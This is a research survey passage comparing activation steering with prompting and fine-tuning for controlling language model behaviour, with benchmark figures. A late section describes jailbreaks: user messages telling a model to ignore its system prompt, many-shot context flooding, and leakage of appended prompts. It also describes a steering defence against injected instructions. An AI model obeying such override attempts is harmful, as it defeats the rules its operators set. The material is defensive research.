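The unedited model finished about 7% of its answers, and nearly all of those were correct. In Syed's reproduction, the edited model finished 67.8% of its answers and got 76.8% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 52.1%. Accuracy rose because the model finished almost ten times as many answers, even though a smaller share of the finished answers was correct. In the earlier formula for capability loss, kr + cr², k is negative when the unwanted behaviour causes errors. A weak push then raises accuracy, so it would be worth making even if the repetition itself were not a problem.

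The edit still did some of the usual damage. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) took problems that the unedited model finished only some of the time, and compared the answers that the edit rescued from looping with the unedited model's own finished answers. On MATH-500, 97.8% of the rescued answers were correct, compared with 98.5% of the unedited model's, a difference well within noise. The rescued answers were 1.7 points less accurate on GSM8K and 5.5 points less accurate on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Both losses were statistically clear, but the extra finished answers far outweighed them.

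Pushing too hard also loses part of the gain. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that, in a separate editing run, correct answers to 48 questions rose from 7 to 28 at a strength of 1 but only to 18 at a strength of 2. Syed found the same pattern on all 500 problems when he combined Astra's edit with a second one that makes the model stop sooner. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 59.8% with the second edit at quarter strength and to 62.2% at half strength, then fell to 49.7% at full strength. At full strength the model hardly ever ran out of tokens, but half of its answers were shorter than about 1,070 tokens, and it had probably stopped reasoning too early.

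Steering with constant vectors can also stop the loops. Syed trained a small edit on the model's own correct answers and found that it acted almost like three fixed vectors, one in each of the first three layers. Adding those vectors to the unedited model raised accuracy on 96 problems from 11.5% to 45.8% with a 4,096-token limit. The improvement may not extend to other tasks. A larger edit from the same training scored 23.8% on the programming problems of HumanEval, compared with 27.4% for the unedited model, though this difference could be due to chance.

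Most of the gain came from abilities the model already had. When Yang and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning mode, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 48.6%, compared with 51.7% for Astra's edit in their reproduction. Answers averaged 8,300 tokens without the reasoning mode and 21,900 with the edit, so neither option is better on both accuracy and length. An engineer should try such a setting before building a vector.

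An engineer can estimate in advance whether suppressing a behaviour might improve capability by counting how many of the unsteered model's wrong answers the behaviour caused. In Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra found no edit that meaningfully improved mathematics. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals caused most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's errors, so suppressing them helped. Flattery causes few mistakes in ordinary mathematics problems, but agreeing with a user's wrong answer is itself a mistake. If 10% of test answers are wrong because the model agreed with the user, and it would otherwise get half of them right, suppressing the behaviour can add at most five percentage points, minus any damage from the push.

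## Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector that does little damage is still a poor choice if prompting or fine-tuning achieves the same effect with less damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, published in October 2026, compares all three approaches using SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures. The paper covers 23 methods (19 steering, two prompting and two fine-tuning) on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

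### How SteerScope adds up side effects

Each method had to make the models work a given concept into their answers, in most cases for 500 concepts. In the main prompting method, a language model writes an instruction for each concept that goes before the user's request. A simpler prompting method uses the same sentence each time, changing only the concept's name. Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them fixed and trains a small correction to them.

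One of the 15 measures is concept expression, which a judge rates from 0 to 2. Three others cover how well a method carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much its results depend on which examples are used. The remaining eleven measure side effects on relevance to the user's request, fluency, knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

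To combine the eleven, SteerScope first turns each into a loss:

d = (x₀ − x) / s

Here x₀ is the score without the intervention, x is the score with it, and s is the width of the scale, which is 2 for the judge's ratings and 1 for everything else. The sign changes for measures where a lower score is better. The composite side effect is the unweighted average of the eleven losses. Suppose fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4, MMLU accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and compliance with harmful requests rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The losses are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, so if the other eight scores don't change, the composite is 0.40/11, or about 0.036.

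This average works better for broad comparisons than for limiting capability loss. If accuracy in mathematics fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, the average would be only 0.018, and small gains on other measures could cancel that out.

### No steering method dominated the written prompt

On both models, every activation steering method that raised concept expression more than the written prompt did also had a larger composite side effect. One of the strongest methods was A-PSR, which learns a steering direction at every layer and a gate that adjusts how strongly the steering is applied to each token. At its chosen strength, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. For the same concept expression, trained interventions generally had fewer side effects than methods that compute a direction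 straight from activations.

The result hardly depends on weighting the eleven side effects equally. With a million sets of weights drawn uniformly at random, the written prompt was undominated in more than 99.8% of cases on each model. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. However, a steering method that expresses the concept more strongly than the prompt can also be on the Pareto frontier.

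Comparing results across languages shows how a simple steering method differs from a learned one. The next table gives changes on the judge's two-point scales for Gemma 2 2B, with English before each slash and the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after it.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
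| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The written prompt beats the difference of means on all three measures, in English and in the other languages. A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than the prompt but loses more relevance and fluency. The same is true on the 9B model, where A-PSR raises concept expression in English by 1.41 points and the written prompt raises it by 1.08. The prompt also beats LoRA on all three measures on that model.

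Prompting can also produce strong expression. On the 9B model, the simple fixed sentence raised expression by 1.45 points, more than A-PSR did, and slightly improved fluency, but it reduced relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR. A-PSR also relies partly on prompting, because its training uses the same written instructions that the main prompting method puts before each request.

On the 2B model, several steering methods raised MMLU accuracy at low strengths. Reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain came from the direction itself, not from a general benefit of small disturbances. In the earlier formula for capability loss, kr + cr², these directions have a negative k. Subtracting such a vector to suppress the concept makes k positive, so accuracy starts to fall even at low strengths.

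### What has changed since *AxBench*

*AxBench* made the same comparison in January 2025 on the same two models, scoring each method by the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency. Averaged over two layers in each model, prompting scored 0.894 out of 2. LoRA scored 0.615, the best steering method 0.543, the difference of means 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. Prompting's score also rose most with the larger model, from about 0.7 to 1.07.

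These figures also show how much the layer matters. In the 2B model, the difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 but only 0.178 at layer 20, which SteerScope uses for every method that steers a single layer. The difference of means would probably have scored higher in the comparison above at a better layer, though prompting scored around 0.7 at both layers.

Steering methods have since improved. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of answers with and without a concept. Training aims to make the answer with the concept more likely when the vector is added, and the answer without it more likely when the vector's direction is removed. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the vector scored 0.756 and prompting scored 0.698. On the larger Gemma 3 27B, prompting still did better, scoring 1.547 to the vector's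 1.269.

Features have also done better when selected more carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to help choose and label features, which brought the features' score close to LoRA's. By late 2026, A-PSR had overtaken prompting on the *AxBench* score, but that score includes only two side effects, relevance and fluency. A-PSR does not beat prompting outright on SteerScope, which includes eleven.

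### Using a prompt and a vector together

An engineer can combine steering with prompting. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested prompts, difference-of-means vectors and combinations of both on summaries of chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and tried to control topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

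Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models and about equal control in larger ones. At steering coefficients above 2 or below −2, the summaries included false details that matched the target, such as happy events missing from the article, and at still higher strengths they repeated the same words. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

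Combining steering with a prompt offered the best balance at moderate strengths. In Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to move the average sentiment score to 0.5, but a matching prompt reduced this to 0.5. If damage grows with the square of the coefficient, a third of the strength causes a ninth of the damage. But when Braun and colleagues steered the topic of summaries with coefficients above 1, quality was worse with the prompt than without it. Adding a prompt to Auto Steer preserved more accuracy than Auto Steer alone, but less than prompting alone.

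### Does this carry over to removing a behaviour?

Both *AxBench* and SteerScope mostly test whether a method can add a concept. Removing a concept differs in ways that could favour either approach. Forcing an irrelevant subject into an answer almost inevitably makes it less relevant, but leaving out flattery need not. Ablation and clamping to zero can also suppress a behaviour while barely changing activations where it is absent, and adding a concept has no equivalent. An instruction to avoid something may be harder to follow than an instruction to mention it.

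The summaries provide a little evidence on how well each method removes content. In Llama 3.2 1B, a prompt discouraging a topic lowered the topic's average score only from 0.14 to 0.13, while steering lowered it to 0.10 at a coefficient of −1 and 0.02 at −2. The ordinary summaries contained almost no toxicity, so neither method could reduce it much.

Wu and colleagues tested removal more directly. They rewrote requests to elicit a concept, then tried to keep it out of the answers, either with a system prompt or by subtracting a RePS vector. They scored the answers with the *AxBench* harmonic mean, reversing the concept rating so that 2 meant the concept was absent.

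| Model | System prompt | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.205 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.297 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.258 | 1.031 |

Prompting outperformed steering in every model, including at the other layers tested in the two smaller models. Prompting therefore also works better for removing concepts, at least for concepts like those in *AxBench* and when steering subtracts a vector. The test doesn't cover ablation or clamping, and its score doesn't measure knowledge or reasoning.

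A steering vector can also suppress behaviour the engineer wanted to keep. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means vector meant to reduce sycophancy also reduced agreement with factually correct statements. The model represented the two kinds of agreement in different regions of activation space, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. An engineer comparing a prompt with a vector should therefore also count how often each makes the model reject a true statement.

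### Steering during training

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors introduced a way to combine fine-tuning with steering. A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait, such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can build one from just a description of the trait. An engineer can subtract the vector while the model runs, as with any steering vector. In preventative steering, the engineer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, and removes it afterwards.

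Steering towards an unwanted trait during fine-tuning reduces how much of that trait the weights learn. Suppose the training data contain flattering answers. Without steering, fine-tuning changes the weights to make the model more flattering. If the vector already makes the model flattering, fine-tuning changes the weights less in that direction, and the trait largely disappears when the engineer removes the vector.

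Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared the two ways of using a hallucination vector on Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 facts more recent than its original training data, with 20 differently worded conversations for each fact. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. They then adjusted each method until hallucination returned to its original level.

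| Method | Accuracy on the new facts (%) | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93 | – |
| Subtracting the vector at run time | 37 | large loss |
| Adding the vector during training | 79 | almost none |

At equal suppression, steering at run time reduced newly learned knowledge by 56 points, and preventative steering reduced it by 14. This fits the earlier suggestion that a hallucination vector may also contain some of the model's tendency to state facts it has learned. Subtracting the vector at run time would weaken that tendency on every question, while a preventatively steered model can still learn the individual facts in its weights.

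Preventative steering may also help when the training data are harmless. In the same experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary medical answers, or on the model's own answers, did not increase sycophancy or hallucination. Adding the vectors during that training lowered both scores to about zero and changed the MMLU score negligibly. An engineer could therefore use the method to remove a mild existing tendency, though this requires a fine-tuning run.

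A later audit found less complete suppression. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that made them sycophantic or prone to hallucination, raising the traits to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy still ranged from 28% to 76% across the models and hallucination from 70% to 95%. They steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi had steered all layers, which may account for part of the difference. The two studies also used different data.

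Tang and colleagues recorded trait scores below 6% with run-time steering, but they applied it to the original models, which showed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time. Their figures therefore don't show which method suppresses more from the same starting point. Across the range of preventative steering strengths, MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points and coherence held steady, but refusal changed a lot. Training on the hallucination data had made the models far more willing to answer harmful requests. In Qwen2.5 7B, preventative steering cut the success rate of such requests from 72% to 4%. The sycophancy vector raised the rate slightly in Llama 3.1 8B, from 8% to 12%. Preventative steering therefore needs the same safety tests as run-time steering.

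### When a prompt is not a full substitute

A user's message can counteract a system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that a program could check and user requests that told the model to ignore its system prompt. They placed the system prompt either before or after the user's request. The scores use the same two-point scale as before.

| Model | Prompt before the request | Prompt after the request | Subtracting the vector |
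|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

Steering did far better here, and the prompts held up worse in the larger model. Wu and colleagues explain that a model that follows instructions well also follows an instruction to disregard earlier ones. The user's text can't cancel a steering vector in this way, although it can still influence the model through the activations. At one of two layers in Gemma 2 9B, however, the better prompt beat steering by 0.561 to 0.518.

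Another jailbreak fills the context with examples of the rule being broken. Against this attack on Gemma 3 12B, steering again did much better than a prompt placed before the request, but only about as well as one placed after it. However, the model tends to reveal the contents of a prompt placed after the request. Prompting's advantage on ordinary requests still outweighs these weaknesses for a product whose users have no motive to try to override its rules.

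Prompting also works only if the model can control the behaviour on request. If an instruction to be objective doesn't stop a model from agreeing with its users, changing its activations may still work. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) examined sycophancy in three mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small networks. They asked each question with and without a statement of the user's belief, and measured how far the statement moved the model towards the user's answer. Activation edits that adjusted to the strength of the belief signal removed up to 90% of this shift. They largely preserved accuracy on GSM8K but lost some on MMLU.

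The same limit applies to training-time methods. Inoculation prompting works like preventative steering but uses an instruction to bring out the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested both on three behaviours that no prompt could reliably produce: writing in a cipher the model did not know, hate speech from a model trained to refuse it, and sycophancy from a model not trained to follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods, while preventative steering performed well in two of the three cases. A small set of weights trained to produce the trait, attached during fine-tuning and then removed, worked in all three.

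The third limitation of prompts is that they have no coefficient for adjusting their strength. Suppose a system prompt reduces flattery from 40% of answers to 15% but lowers accuracy by two points. If the engineer can accept a loss of only one point, they can't apply half of the prompt and have to look for a milder wording, whose effect is hard to predict. If they can accept three points, adding a weak steering vector might reduce flattery further. A LoRA correction from fine-tuning can be scaled like a steering vector, as long as the engineer keeps it separate from the original weights.

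### Data, compute and access

The next table compares what an engineer needs to change one behaviour with each method. The data amounts come from the experiments above and are not strict minimums.

| Option | Data | Work to build it | Access | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | none, or a few examples | writing and rewriting text | ordinary interface | extra tokens in every request |
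| Difference of means | 144 labelled examples | one pass over the examples | activations | one vector addition per token |
| Learned vector (RePS) | 72 pairs of answers | 18 passes, plus a search for settings | activations and gradients | one vector addition per token |
| LoRA | 72 examples of the target behaviour | 24 passes, plus a search for settings | weights or a fine-tuning service | none once merged into the weights |
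| Preventative steering | fine-tuning data and a persona vector | one fine-tuning run per strength | weights and activations during training | none |

Labelled examples are rarely the main expense. In *AxBench*, a language model generated them for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 would cost under one cent. But scarce data affects learned methods more than prompting, which needs no examples. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR improved the *AxBench* score of Gemma 2 2B by 0.63, compared with 0.79 for the written prompt. Gates, which learn when to steer, can need far more data. *FineSteer* (2026) criticises AlphaSteer, which uses one, for needing 12,000 general queries to train.

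Training one vector takes little compute, but finding good settings requires many training runs. Wu and colleagues allowed each combination of method and training objective 72 trial runs on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on Gemma 3. Full fine-tuning takes so much more compute that both *AxBench* and SteerScope tested it on only 20 of their 500 concepts.

Fine-tuning is more attractive when every request needs the same change, because merged weights run at the original speed on ordinary software. If different customers need different changes, the server has to keep several LoRA corrections and swap between them, which takes extra compute during generation. With steering, the server only has to change a vector or a coefficient.

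Testing a steering method can take longer than building it. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes a steering defence against malicious instructions hidden in the documents a model reads. Recording the activations and fitting the defence took between 1 and 2.3 hours on one multi-processor machine, depending on the model, but evaluation took up most of the total time. For one larger model, testing the range of settings took 12.2 hours. A prompt takes minutes to write, but an engineer who wants to measure its effect on mathematics or refusal has to run the same tests.

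Steering requires access to the model's activations, which often rules it out before any of these drawbacks matter. When a company offers a model only through an interface, the engineer can still write a prompt, or pay for fine-tuning if the company sells it.
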